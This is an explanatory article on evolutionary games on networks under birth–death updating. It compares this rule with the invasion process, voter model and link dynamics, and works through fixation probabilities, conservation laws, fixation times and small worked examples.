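# Evolutionary games on networks under birth–death updating, and when they reduce to the invasion process

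## What are an evolutionary game on a network and an invasion process?

An evolutionary game on a network is a mathematical model of a population whose members interact only with their neighbours. Each member follows a strategy, earns a payoff that depends on the strategies around it, and passes on its own strategy at a rate that depends on that payoff. Offspring settle next to their parents, so strategies spread locally. Biologists use such models mainly to ask how cooperation can survive natural selection when it lowers the payoff of the individual that practises it. Reproduction in the model can represent either biological reproduction or imitation.

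An invasion process is a simpler model from statistical physics. Every node of a network holds one of two states. At each step, a random node copies its state onto a random neighbour, and this repeats until all nodes hold the same state. There are no payoffs, though a biased version gives one of the states a fixed advantage.

Games on networks can use different rules for who reproduces and whom the offspring replaces. The birth–death rule first selects an individual to reproduce, then selects a neighbour for its offspring to replace. The invasion process follows the same order, so Masuda (2008), in *Directionality of contact networks suppresses selection pressure in evolutionary dynamics*, treated it as equivalent to the birth–death rule for games. The extent of this equivalence depends on where fitness comes from, which differs between the two models.

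### Networks and payoffs

A network, or graph, consists of N nodes and edges that join pairs of them. Every node always holds exactly one individual. Two nodes joined by an edge are neighbours, and the number of neighbours of node i is its degree, k_i. In a regular graph, all nodes have the same degree. The complete graph, which has an edge between every two nodes, represents a well-mixed population, where any two individuals can meet. In a star, the usual example of a graph with very unequal degrees, one hub is joined to N − 1 leaves that have no other neighbours. Unless stated otherwise, edges work in both directions and a path connects every two nodes.

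Edges may also carry weights, where w_ij = w_ji measures how often i and j come into contact. Dividing w_ij by the total weight at node i gives p_ij, the share of i's contacts that involve j. Without weights, p_ij is 1/k_i for each neighbour j. The shares p_ij and p_ji can differ. On a star without weights, for example, a leaf has all its contacts with the hub, while the hub has 1/(N − 1) of its contacts with that leaf. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (Chowdhury, 2026) uses these shares both to average the payoffs from the game and to determine where offspring go.

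A payoff matrix lists what each strategy earns against every strategy, including itself. The standard game for studying cooperation is the donation game, a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a defector pays and gives nothing.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | b − c | −c |
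| Defector earns | b | 0 |

A defector always earns c more than a cooperator would against the same partner. But two cooperators earn b − c each, while two defectors earn nothing.

On a network each individual plays with all its neighbours, and its payoff u_i is the average over those encounters. Let x_i be 1 if node i holds a cooperator and 0 if it holds a defector. Then

u_i = −c x_i + b Σ_j p_ij x_j,

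where the sum is the fraction of cooperators among i's contacts. A cooperator with three neighbours, two of them cooperators, has a payoff of 2b/3 − c. Some authors add the payoffs up instead. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, do so, and the same cooperator then gets 2b − 3c. On a regular graph the sum is the average times a constant. On other graphs it gives well-connected individuals more weight.

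### From payoff to fitness

Fitness is an individual's relative propensity to reproduce. The usual map from payoff to fitness is

F_i = 1 + δu_i,

where the 1 stands for everything in the individual's life that has nothing to do with the game, and δ, the selection strength, sets how much the game counts. An alternative is F_i = exp(δu_i), which for small δ agrees with the linear form to first order. Fitness has to stay positive. The worst payoff in the donation game is −c, which befalls a cooperator among defectors, so the linear map needs δc to be less than 1; the exponential map has no such limit. Ohtsuki and Hauert's group writes fitness as 1 − w plus w times the payoff. This is the same model with δ = w/(1 − w), because only ratios of fitness enter the rules. Most exact results concern weak selection, the limit of small δ, in which only the first-order effect of payoffs matters.

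If δ = 0, the neutral case, everyone has fitness 1 and the types differ only in name. Under constant selection, each type has a fixed fitness, r for mutants and 1 for residents, regardless of an individual's position or neighbours. In a game, an individual's fitness depends on the types of those it interacts with. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, which *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) defines as selection in which fitness depends on the relative abundances of the types. On a network, fitness also depends on how the types are arranged, which doesn't matter in a well-mixed population. Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.1, and everyone has three neighbours. A cooperator's fitness then ranges from 0.9 if all its neighbours defect to 1.2 if they all cooperate, and a defector's ranges from 1 to 1.3 in the same way. An individual's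 fitness can therefore change when a neighbour changes type, even if its own type stays the same.

Offspring inherit their parent's type, and unless a model adds mutation, a type that has died out cannot return. On a finite connected network, one type therefore ends up at every node. Biologists call this fixation, and the fixation probability is the chance that the descendants of a single mutant take over. In a game, ρ_C is the probability that one cooperator, placed at a random node among N − 1 defectors, turns the whole population to cooperation, and ρ_D is the probability that one defector among cooperators does the reverse. Selection favours cooperation over defection if ρ_C is larger than ρ_D. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) uses this criterion. Another test compares ρ_C with 1/N, the fixation probability of a randomly placed neutral mutant.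 This value is 1/N because exactly one of the N founding lineages takes over, and neutral lineages differ only in position. The two tests can give different results, since in some games both ρ_C and ρ_D exceed 1/N.

### Update rules from biology

Payoffs and fitness do not yet make a process. An update rule has to settle who reproduces and whom the offspring replaces.

The biological line starts with the Moran process, which Patrick Moran introduced in 1958 for a well-mixed population under constant selection. Each step has two parts:

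1. Draw a parent from the whole population, with probability proportional to fitness.
2. Draw one of the other N − 1 individuals with equal probability and replace it with a copy of the parent.

The population size stays at N. Some versions also let the offspring replace its own parent, which amounts to giving every node an edge to itself.

The study of evolutionary games in space has a separate origin, which Allen and Nowak (2014), in *Games on graphs*, trace to Martin Nowak and Robert May's simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma on lattices, where successful individuals reproduced into neighbouring sites. In 2005 Erez Lieberman, Christoph Hauert and Martin Nowak studied the Moran process on graphs, mostly with constant fitness. A year later Ohtsuki, Hauert, Lieberman and Nowak used a game to determine fitness and compared several update rules, two of which matter most here.

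Birth–death updating (BD) keeps Moran's order:

1. Draw a parent i from the whole population, with probability F_i / Σ_k F_k.
2. Draw one of its neighbours j, with probability p_ij, and replace it with a copy of i.

In a given step, i's offspring therefore replaces j with probability F_i p_ij / Σ_k F_k. The whole population competes to reproduce, so the fitness of the neighbour that dies is only one of the N terms in the sum. On the complete graph, birth–death updating is the Moran process.

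Death–birth updating (DB) turns the order round:

1. Draw an individual j to die, each with probability 1/N.
2. Let its neighbours compete for the vacancy. Neighbour i fills it with probability w_ij F_i / Σ_l w_lj F_l.

Under death–birth (DB) updating, only the neighbours of the dead individual compete. Ohtsuki and Nowak observed in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* that birth–death (BD) and DB updating each consist of two random choices, with fitness affecting only the first under BD and only the second under DB. In games, this difference can determine whether selection ever favours cooperation.

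### Update rules from physics

Physicists arrived from the voter model, which probabilists introduced in the 1970s. The name comes from a picture of voters with two possible opinions and no convictions:

1. Pick a node, each with probability 1/N.
2. Let it adopt the state of a random neighbour.

The model is prominent more because it is tractable than because it is realistic. *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks*, a 2017 review, describes it as one of the few interacting many-particle systems that can be solved exactly in all spatial dimensions. On a regular lattice, it makes no difference whether the chosen node copies its neighbour or the neighbour copies the chosen node. Physicists later applied the model to networks whose nodes have different degrees, where the direction of copying does matter.

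In 2005 Castellano, in *Effect of network topology on the ordering dynamics of voter models*, reversed the direction on purpose and named the result the reverse voter model. It is the invasion process:

1. Pick a node, each with probability 1/N.
2. Copy its state onto a random neighbour.

Sood, Antal and Redner (2007), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, put the contrast in terms of trade: a node imports a state in the voter model and exports one in the invasion process. Between the two lies link dynamics, which gives neither end of an edge priority:

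1. Pick an edge, all edges being equally likely.
2. Copy the state at one end to the other, in a random direction.

The voter model, the invasion process and link dynamics differ in the probability that a node x takes on the state of its neighbour y in one step. On an unweighted network, this probability is 1/(N k_x) in the voter model, where k_x is the degree of the receiver x, and 1/(N k_y) in the invasion process, where k_y is the degree of the sender y. Under link dynamics, it is 1/N divided by the average degree. The three probabilities are equal if all nodes have the same degree.

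In Castellano's example of a star with N nodes, the three rules update the hub at very different rates. The voter model updates the hub only when it picks the hub, which has probability 1/N. Link dynamics updates it half the time, because every edge has the hub at one end. The invasion process updates it whenever it picks a leaf, because the leaf copies itself onto its only neighbour, the hub. This has probability 1 − 1/N, so when N is 100, the invasion process updates the hub in 99% of steps on average, compared with 1% for the voter model.

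The processes described so far do not involve fitness. Antal, Redner and Sood added it in *Evolutionary dynamics on degree-heterogeneous graphs* (2006), using three models of constant selection in which one state has fitness 1 and the other 1 − s, with s between 0 and 1. In the biased invasion process, a node reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness. In the biased voter model, a node adopts a neighbour's state with probability proportional to the inverse of its own fitness, so the less fit state changes more often. In biased link dynamics, the fitter node on the chosen edge is more likely to pass its state to the other.

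That paper brought the two lines of research together. It cites both Moran's 1958 article and the 2005 work on evolution on graphs, along with physics research on the voter model. Tibor Antal soon moved from the physics department at Boston University to Harvard's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics, where Nowak worked. Masuda then presented the biologists' and physicists' rules together under common labels.

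### Names that mislead

Those labels vary from paper to paper. There are four rules in all, because fitness can affect the choice of who dies as well as the choice of who reproduces.

| Order of events and role of fitness | Masuda | Allen and Nowak | Allen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth first; fitness decides who reproduces | BD-B | BD | Bd |
| Death first; fitness decides who fills the vacancy | DB-B | DB | dB |
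| Birth first; fitness decides which neighbour dies | BD-D | BD-D | bD |
| Death first; fitness decides who dies | DB-D | DB-D | Db |

In the last column, a capital letter marks the event on which selection acts. Recent work tends to follow this convention, including *Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and Chowdhury's paper.

Physicists' names for these processes and quantities can also be confusing. *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, a 2007 review, lists the invasion process as "reverse (or invasion) voter dynamics". Sood, Antal and Redner use "exit probability" for what biologists call a fixation probability, and "consensus" for fixation. The biased voter model corresponds to the last row of the table, where fitness determines who dies. Antal and colleagues describe it as equivalent to a random death followed by competition among the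 neighbours, but Masuda treats the two as separate rules. Symbols also vary between papers. Masuda uses f_i for a fitness, while Allen and colleagues use it for a payoff. In the work of Brewster and colleagues, δ is the probability that a step follows the death–birth rule.

The name most likely to mislead is "birth–death". In probability theory, a birth–death process is a Markov chain, a random process whose next move depends only on its present state, whose states are whole numbers and which moves up or down by at most one at a time. The Moran process is one, with the number of mutants as its state. Birth–death updating on a network also changes the number of mutants by at most one per step, but its state is which type occupies each node. With two types and N nodes, there are 2^N such configurations but only N + 1 possible counts, and two configurations with the same count can have different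 futures. Calling the process on counts a "one-dimensional birth–death chain" distinguishes it from the update rule.

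## In what sense is the birth–death rule for games the same as the invasion process?

Right after defining birth–death updating, Masuda states that it is equivalent both to the birth–death rule that Ohtsuki and colleagues and Ohtsuki and Nowak used for games on undirected networks and to the invasion process of Antal and colleagues. It is also the rule from the 2005 work on the Moran process on graphs. Masuda gives no proof, though one takes only a few lines. But Masuda's definition restricts each individual's fitness to r or 1, and the papers on games don't have this restriction.

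Later authors often use "invasion process" as another name for birth–death updating. Examples are Shakarian, Roos and Moores (2013), in *A Novel Analytical Method for Evolutionary Graph Theory Problems*, and Kaveh, Komarova and Kohandel (2015), in *The duality of spatial death–birth and birth–death processes*. Both papers study mutants with a fixed fitness, for which the names are interchangeable. For games, whether the two are the same depends on whether we compare only the rule for copying types or the whole process, including how individuals get their fitness.

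### The shared replacement probability

Under birth–death updating on an unweighted network, the offspring of i replaces a given neighbour j in one step with probability

P(i → j) = F_i / (k_i Σ_l F_l).

Masuda gives this formula for individuals with fitness r or 1, and the rule for games leads to it in the same way. In the biased invasion process, Sood and colleagues pick the invader with probability f/(N⟨f⟩), where f is its fitness and ⟨f⟩ is the population's mean fitness. Since N⟨f⟩ is the total fitness, this probability equals F_i / Σ_l F_l. The invader then exports its state to a random neighbour, which contributes the factor 1/k_i. On a weighted network, p_ij replaces 1/k_i in all of these rules.

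Payoffs affect the formula only through F_i, and this is where the models differ. In the biased invasion process, F_i depends only on the type at node i, whereas in a game it also depends on the types of i's neighbours. This makes it considerably harder to work out how often each type spreads. Ohtsuki and colleagues have to sort the possible parents by how many neighbours of each type they have, because these numbers determine both the parent's fitness and the chance that its offspring replaces a neighbour of the other type.

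Allen and Nowak divide each step of a game into three operations: compute everyone's fitness from the current types, choose a parent and a place for its offspring, and update the type at that place. A program that simulates these steps can also run the biased invasion process if one replaces the function that computes fitness. When the hub of a star changes type, every node's fitness may change in a game, but only the hub's changes in the invasion process.

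### What the equivalence covers

Without selection (δ = 0), the two processes are identical, because every F_i is 1 and the replacement probability is 1/(N k_i) for any network and payoff matrix. Allen and Nowak point out that all the update rules in their review reduce to the same process at δ = 0, but they assume a vertex-transitive graph, one that looks the same from every node. On a star, birth–death and death–birth updating differ even without selection, but birth–death updating still matches the invasion process.

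With selection, the processes also coincide if each type earns the same payoff against either partner, so that both entries in each row of the payoff matrix are equal. Suppose mutants always earn p and residents always earn q. Averaging over neighbours leaves these payoffs unchanged, and the game is the biased invasion process with

r = (1 + δp) / (1 + δq).

The donation game with b = 0 is of this kind, with r = 1 − δc for cooperators. The result relies on averaging payoffs. If individuals add them up instead, a mutant with k neighbours earns kp, so its fitness depends on its position unless the graph is regular.

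In other games, the copying rule is still the same, but r is generally no longer a constant. To see what replaces it, consider an edge between a cooperator at i and a defector at j. Only edges like this one matter, because copying a type onto itself changes nothing. The probabilities of replacement in the two directions have the ratio

P(i → j) / P(j → i) = (F_i / F_j) × (k_j / k_i).

The factor k_j / k_i comes from the network and is the same in both models. In the biased invasion process, F_i / F_j equals r on every such edge. In a game, it can take several values at once. Suppose four nodes in a row hold a cooperator, a defector and two more cooperators, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.1. The defector has two cooperating neighbours and a fitness of 1.30. The cooperator on its left has no other neighbour, so its fitness is 0.90 and the ratio is 0.69. The cooperator on its right also has a cooperating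 neighbour, which raises its fitness to 1.05 and the ratio to 0.81. The ratio that replaces r therefore depends on both the configuration and the edge. One exception is a network of two nodes, which has only one kind of mixed configuration, so any game on it has a single ratio.

The total fitness in the denominator also depends on the configuration in both models. In the biased invasion process with m mutants, a given mutant reproduces with probability r/(mr + N − m), which changes with m unless r = 1. This dependence makes it harder for Shakarian and colleagues to track the probability that each node holds a mutant. At neutrality, every node reproduces with probability 1/N, and they get a simple recursion. For other values of r, they doubt that a concise formula exists. However, the total fitness cancels from the ratio above, so it doesn't distinguish games from constant selection.

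Masuda notes at the end of the paper that fitness in games depends on the neighbours' types, and that the results are therefore "not immediately applicable to evolutionary games." Properties of the copying rule do carry over. In both models, a step changes at most one node, changes happen only where the two types meet, and one type eventually takes over as long as every fitness is positive. But a formula for the fixation probability in terms of r needs a separate argument to apply to a game.

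### Link dynamics with rescaled weights

Birth–death updating also has an exact translation into link dynamics. Masuda and Ohtsuki (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics and fixation probabilities in directed networks*, use a version of link dynamics with fitness and directed edges, in which an undirected edge counts as two edges in opposite directions. Each step picks the edge from i to j with probability

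F_i w_ij / Σ_k Σ_l F_k w_kl

and copies the type at i onto j. To turn the invasion process into link dynamics, they divide every weight by the total weight of the edges that leave the same parent:

w′_ij = w_ij / Σ_l w_il.

On an undirected network, these new weights are the contact shares p_ij. The weights leaving each node add up to 1, so the double sum in the denominator reduces to Σ_k F_k. Link dynamics with the new weights therefore picks the edge from i to j with probability F_i w′_ij / Σ_k F_k, which is the replacement probability under birth–death updating.

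Masuda and Ohtsuki state this mapping for mutants of any fixed fitness r. The algebra uses only the fitness values at the current step, so it also works for a game, provided fitness acts on the parent. Another version of link dynamics picks edges by the inverse fitness of the individual that would be replaced. Masuda notes that with two fixed fitness values, the versions differ only in time scale. In a game they can also differ in outcome, because switching to this version divides the weight of each edge between i and j by F_i F_j. This product is r on every edge between a mutant and a resident under constant selection, but it can vary from edge to edge in a game.

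Because the new weights, rather than the update rule, now account for degree, they usually differ between the two directions of an edge, even if the original weights did not. On an unweighted star, the edge from a leaf to the hub gets weight 1, and the edge from the hub to that leaf gets weight 1/(N − 1). Masuda uses this to solve two models with one set of equations, treating birth–death updating on the ordinary star as link dynamics on a star whose inward edges weigh N − 1 times as much as its outward edges.

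### Steps and clocks

The two papers on the biased invasion process appear to give different replacement probabilities. Antal and colleagues pick a node uniformly at random and let it reproduce with a probability equal to its fitness, which is 1 or 1 − s. Otherwise nothing happens. Node i therefore replaces its neighbour j with probability F_i/(N k_i). Sood and colleagues divide by the total fitness instead of N, so every step includes a reproduction. For their calculations they switch to continuous time, in which each individual reproduces at a rate proportional to its fitness.

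All of these versions have the same fixation probabilities. Let h(s) be the probability that mutants take over from configuration s, and let q(s → s′) be the probability, or the rate in continuous time, of a change from s to a different configuration s′. Then

h(s) Σ q(s → s′) = Σ q(s → s′) h(s′),

where both sums run over all s′. Multiplying every q out of s by the same positive number leaves the equation as it was. Replacing the total fitness with N does exactly that, and so does moving to continuous time. The number may be different for each s, which is why the argument also covers games, where total fitness changes with the arrangement of the types.

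The choice between continuous and discrete time does affect how long fixation takes. Sood and colleagues show that the continuous-time process is the discrete one with a random waiting time before each reproduction, whose mean is 1/(N⟨f⟩). In a donation game, more cooperation shortens this mean wait. With three individuals, b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.1, the total fitness N⟨f⟩ is 3.0 if everyone defects and 3.6 if everyone cooperates. In continuous time, reproduction is 20% more frequent when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, while in discrete time there is one reproduction per step in both cases.

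Even two discrete versions can differ in how many steps it takes for one type to take over. Suppose the three individuals form a path and a single cooperator starts at one end. If every step includes a reproduction, one type takes over after 5.8 steps on average. Under the scheme of Antal and colleagues, fitness has to be a probability, so one can divide it by 1.3, its largest possible value during the contest, and the average is then 7.0 steps. The cooperator's chance of taking over is 0.31 in both versions.

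### A game on a three-node path

A path of three nodes is small enough to solve completely and shows what happens when r is not constant. The middle node has two neighbours and each end has one. The game is again the donation game with b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.1 and averaged payoffs.

A single cooperator at an end has one neighbour, a defector, so its payoff is −1 and its fitness is 0.90. The defector in the middle has one cooperator among its two neighbours, so its payoff is 1.5 and its fitness is 1.15. The ratio of the cooperator's fitness to the middle defector's is 0.90/1.15 = 0.78. If the single cooperator is in the middle instead, its fitness is still 0.90, but each defector has a cooperator as its only neighbour and a fitness of 1.30, so the ratio is 0.90/1.30 = 0.69.

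The table lists the four mixed configurations, with C for a cooperator and D for a defector. Mirror images behave the same way. The last two columns give the chances of gaining and losing a cooperator in one step, each multiplied by the total fitness.

| Configuration | Fitness of the three nodes | Total fitness | Gain a cooperator | Lose a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDD | 0.90, 1.15, 1.00 | 3.05 | 0.900 | 0.575 |
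| DCD | 1.30, 0.90, 1.30 | 3.50 | 0.900 | 2.600 |
| CCD | 1.20, 1.05, 1.30 | 3.55 | 0.525 | 1.300 |
| CDC | 0.90, 1.30, 0.90 | 3.10 | 1.800 | 1.300 |

In CDD, for example, the cooperator always places its offspring in the middle, which contributes 0.90. The middle defector places half its offspring at the cooperator's end, which contributes 1.15/2 = 0.575. The other half replaces the defector at the far end, which changes nothing.

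Masuda describes how to find exact fixation probabilities on a small network by solving 2^N − 2 linear equations, one for each mixed configuration. The method works for games too, as long as each equation uses the fitness values of its own configuration. Here there are six equations, and symmetry reduces them to four. Starting from CDD, the next change leads either to CCD or to the loss of the last cooperator. From CCD, it leads either to full cooperation or back to CDD. With h for the probability that cooperators take over,

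h(CDD) = 0.900 h(CCD) / 1.475

h(CCD) = [0.525 + 1.300 h(CDD)] / 1.825.

The solution is h(CCD) = 0.5088 and h(CDD) = 0.3105. The other two configurations follow from these:

h(DCD) = 0.900 h(CCD) / 3.500 = 0.1308

h(CDC) = [1.800 + 1.300 h(CDD)] / 3.100 = 0.7108.

A randomly placed cooperator starts at an end two times out of three, so

ρ_C = (2 × 0.3105 + 0.1308) / 3 ≈ 0.251.

A single defector takes over if the cooperators die out, which has probability 1 − 0.5088 = 0.4912 if the defector starts at an end and 1 − 0.7108 = 0.2892 if it starts in the middle, so ρ_D ≈ 0.424. At neutrality ρ_C and ρ_D would both be 1/3, so selection favours defection. The cost of cooperating accounts for less than half of the cooperator's disadvantage. With b = 0, the game is the biased invasion process with r = 0.9, and ρ_C is 0.297. The benefit lowers ρ_C further to 0.251, because a single cooperator helps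 only defectors, including the ones it competes with.

A fixed r can still reproduce ρ_C. On this path, the required value is r = 0.782. The next table compares the biased invasion process at that value with the game.

| Fixation probability | Neutral | Game | Fixed r = 0.782 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator starting at an end | 0.4000 | 0.3105 | 0.3055 |
| Cooperator starting in the middle | 0.2000 | 0.1308 | 0.1408 |
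| Average, ρ_C | 0.3333 | 0.2506 | 0.2506 |
| Defector starting at an end | 0.4000 | 0.4912 | 0.4992 |
| Defector starting in the middle | 0.2000 | 0.2892 | 0.2708 |
| Average, ρ_D | 0.3333 | 0.4238 | 0.4231 |

The fixed r also gives a value very close to ρ_D, so it would be hard to tell from the averages alone that fitness depends on neighbours, but the results for separate starting positions show it. The invasion process overestimates the chances of a cooperator that starts in the middle, because it omits the extra fitness that both defectors get from having a cooperator as their only neighbour.

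The fitted value is also of little use for prediction, because finding it required solving the game first. It changes with the network, too. If an edge is added between the two ends of the path to make a triangle, r must be 0.791 to match the triangle's ρ_C for the same game and payoffs. In the biased invasion process, r is a property of the mutant and is the same on every network.

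## How does the invasion process behave on a network when fitness is fixed?

In the biased invasion process, a mutant's chance of taking over depends on r, the network, and the node where it starts. The network and starting node matter even at r = 1, when mutants have no advantage. This neutral case has an exact solution on every undirected network, and the results for other values of r build on it.

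### What neutral copying conserves

Let x_i be 1 if node i holds a mutant and 0 if it holds a resident. Without selection, each neighbour j replaces the individual at i with probability 1/(N k_j) per step. The expected change in x_i is therefore

E[Δx_i] = (1/N) Σ_j (x_j − x_i) / k_j,

where the sum runs over the neighbours of i. Adding this up over all nodes gives the expected change in the number of mutants, which is usually not zero. Take an edge between a mutant with 2 neighbours and a resident with 10. The mutant copies itself across this edge with probability 1/(2N) and the resident does so with probability 1/(10N), so on average the edge adds mutants.

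Sood and colleagues correct for this by giving each node a weight of 1/k_i. Winning the node with 10 neighbours now adds only 1/10 to the mutants' total, while losing the node with 2 neighbours costs 1/2. The expected gain is 1/(2N) × 1/10 and the expected loss is 1/(10N) × 1/2, which are equal. On any edge between i and j, the two directions of copying contribute 1/(N k_i k_j) with opposite signs. The weighted share of mutants,

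ω = Σ_i (x_i / k_i) / Σ_i (1 / k_i),

therefore has an expected change of zero in every configuration. It ends at 1 if the mutants take over and at 0 if they die out, so its expected final value is the probability that they take over. Since the expected value never changes, this probability equals the value of ω at the start. For a single mutant at node i, it is

v_i = (1 / k_i) / Σ_l (1 / k_l).

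Biologists call v_i the reproductive value of node i. The formula is exact on any undirected network; if the edges are weighted, the total weight at a node replaces its degree. On the three-node path it gives the neutral values found earlier, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Well-connected nodes have low reproductive value because every node reproduces equally often, but a node with many neighbours can be replaced by any of them.

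In the voter model, the copying probability depends on the receiver's degree instead of the sender's. The two directions then cancel when each node is weighted by its degree k_i, so a mutant takes over with probability proportional to the degree of the node where it starts. Link dynamics copies in both directions with equal probability, so the number of mutants stays constant on average and a mutant starting at any node takes over with probability 1/N. On a star, the invasion process and these two rules can give very different takeover probabilities.

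| Neutral mutant on a star | Voter model | Link dynamics | Invasion process |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the hub | 1/2 | 1/N | 1/[(N − 1)² + 1] |
| At a given leaf | 1/[2(N − 1)] | 1/N | (N − 1)/[(N − 1)² + 1] |
| At the hub, N = 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| At a given leaf, N = 100 | 0.0051 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |

In the invasion process, a mutant at the hub must reproduce before any leaf does, or a leaf's offspring will replace it. The mutant reproduces first with probability 1/N. The mutants then hold the hub and one leaf, and from there they take over with probability about 1/N. A mutant that starts at the hub therefore takes over with probability of order 1/N².

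### How long one type takes to win

The conservation law gives the probability of each outcome but not how long the process takes to reach one. To estimate the time, Sood and colleagues assume that the degrees of neighbouring nodes are uncorrelated. Two nodes with degrees k_i and k_j are then neighbours with probability k_i k_j / (N⟨k⟩), where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree, and every node has roughly the same mix of neighbours. They count N steps as one unit of time.

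The process then has a fast stage and a slow one. Let ρ be the share of mutants in the whole population and ρ_k their share among nodes of degree k. On average, ρ_k changes at the rate (k/⟨k⟩)(ρ − ρ_k), so it approaches ρ within about one unit of time. After that, the share of mutants is close to ω at every degree.

In the slow stage, ω moves at random. When a node of degree k changes type, ω jumps by 1/(N k ⟨1/k⟩), where ⟨1/k⟩ is the mean inverse degree. If n_k is the fraction of nodes with degree k, such jumps happen 2ω(1 − ω) N n_k k/⟨k⟩ times per unit of time. Multiplying this rate by the square of the jump and adding up over all degrees gives the variance that ω gains per unit of time:

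2ω(1 − ω) / (N⟨k⟩⟨1/k⟩).

On the complete graph the variance is 2ω(1 − ω)/N. The network therefore behaves like a well-mixed population with an effective size of

N_eff = N⟨k⟩⟨1/k⟩,

and the mean time until one type has won is

T = N_eff [ω ln(1/ω) + (1 − ω) ln(1/(1 − ω))].

If half the population are mutants at the start, this is 0.69 N_eff. The same argument for the voter model gives N_eff = N⟨k⟩²/⟨k²⟩, where ⟨k²⟩ is the mean squared degree. Unequal degrees raise N_eff above N for the invasion process, which slows it down, and lower N_eff below N for the voter model, which speeds it up. Suppose half of 1,000 nodes have 4 neighbours and the other half have 12. From an even start, the invasion process takes about 924 units of time and the voter model about 555, compared with 693 for either rule if all degrees are equal.

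The gap widens on networks where n_k falls off with degree as k^−ν, so a few nodes have very many neighbours. For ν between 2 and 3, the mean squared degree grows without limit as the network grows, while ⟨k⟩ and ⟨1/k⟩ approach constants. The time is then proportional to N^(2(ν−2)/(ν−1)) for the voter model and to N for the invasion process. At ν = 2.5, a network a thousand times larger takes a thousand times as long under the invasion process but only a hundred times as long under the voter model. Above ν = 3, both times are proportional to N. Below ν = 2, the mean degree diverges too. The voter model's time then doesn't grow with N, while the invasion process's time grows as N^(3−ν), faster than the population.

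In simulations by Sood and colleagues, the voter model's times agreed well with the theory for exponents from 2.1 to 2.9. On networks whose growth rule correlates the degrees of neighbours, the times differed by less than 15%. Correlations can matter much more in the invasion process. *Ordering in voter models on networks* (Blythe, 2018) studies networks with two groups of nodes, where each node's neighbours are all the nodes of the other group. If one group has a fixed size a and the other grows, the effective size under the invasion process is about N²/a. A star is the case a = 1, so a star with 100 nodes has an effective size of about 10,000, whereas the formula for uncorrelated degrees gives 196. A leaf on a star can change type only when the hub reproduces, which happens on average once in N steps. Blythe confirmed the scaling in simulations that trace pairs of ancestral lines back in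 time.

### A small advantage

Now let mutants have fitness r = 1 + s, with s small and positive. Selection adds a steady upward push to the random motion of ω. Under the same assumption of uncorrelated degrees, the push is s ω(1 − ω)/(⟨k⟩⟨1/k⟩) per unit of time. The random motion contains the same factor 1/(⟨k⟩⟨1/k⟩), so the factor cancels when one is weighed against the other. The probability h(ω) that mutants take over satisfies

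s h′(ω) + h″(ω)/N = 0, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1,

and the solution is

h(ω) = (1 − e^(−sNω)) / (1 − e^(−sN)).

A single mutant at a node of degree k starts with ω = 1/(N k ⟨1/k⟩). If s is much smaller than 1/N, chance dominates and the formula returns the neutral result, 1/(N⟨1/k⟩k). If s is much larger than 1/N but still much smaller than 1, selection dominates and the probability is

s / (⟨1/k⟩ k).

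A mutant's fixation probability is inversely proportional to the degree of its starting node in both regimes. In the example with degrees 4 and 12, a neutral mutant takes over with probability 0.0015 from a node with 4 neighbours and 0.0005 from a node with 12. An advantage of s = 0.01 raises these to 0.0149 and 0.0050, which average 0.0099, the same as in a well-mixed population of 1,000. Antal and colleagues note that the average matches the well-mixed value on all networks with uncorrelated degrees, so starting on a node with few neighbours helps an individual mutant, but unequal degrees don't help mutants on average.

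Sood and colleagues tested the formula on random networks with 1,000 nodes, a mean degree of 8 and a power-law exponent of 2.5. They used s = 0.004, 0.008 and 0.016, so sN was 4, 8 and 16, all in or near the regime where selection dominates. The probability fell in proportion to 1/k, as predicted. In an earlier test, Antal and colleagues started each node as a mutant with probability 1/2 and varied the exponent from 2.1 to 3.0. Their results also followed the predicted curve.

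The discussion at the end of Sood and colleagues' paper has sN⟨k⟩⟨1/k⟩ where the formula above has sN. This conflicts with their own derivation, in which the factor ⟨k⟩⟨1/k⟩ cancels. The discrepancy matters in practice because Masuda uses ⟨k⟩⟨1/k⟩ as the factor by which an uncorrelated network strengthens selection. In the example, this factor is 1.33 and would raise the average fixation probability from 0.0099 to 0.0132.

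### Larger advantages

A different calculation works for any r above 1, provided the network is very large and its degrees are uncorrelated. As long as mutants are rare, they practically never meet, so each one founds a lineage that survives or dies out independently of the others. A mutant at a node of degree k reproduces at rate r, and residents replace it at rate k/⟨k⟩. Let f_k be the probability that its lineage survives, and let f̄ be the same probability for an offspring, averaged over the nodes where it can land. The lineage survives if the mutant reproduces before a resident replaces it and at least one of the two resulting lineages then survives:

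f_k = r / (r + k/⟨k⟩) × [1 − (1 − f_k)(1 − f̄)].

Solving for f_k gives

f_k = c / (k + c), with c = r⟨k⟩f̄.

The definition of f̄ then fixes c through the condition Σ_k n_k k/(k + c) = 1/r. The average of f_k over all nodes is 1 minus this sum, or 1 − 1/r, the same as in a large well-mixed population. The average therefore does not depend on the degree distribution under strong selection either.

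The 1/k law, however, holds only while c is small compared with the degrees. For small s, c is s/⟨1/k⟩ and f_k is close to c/k, as before. With a larger advantage, the fixation probability depends less steeply on degree. At r = 2 in the example, c is 6.9, and a mutant takes over with probability 0.63 from a node with 4 neighbours and 0.37 from a node with 12. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.7, compared with 3 under the 1/k law.

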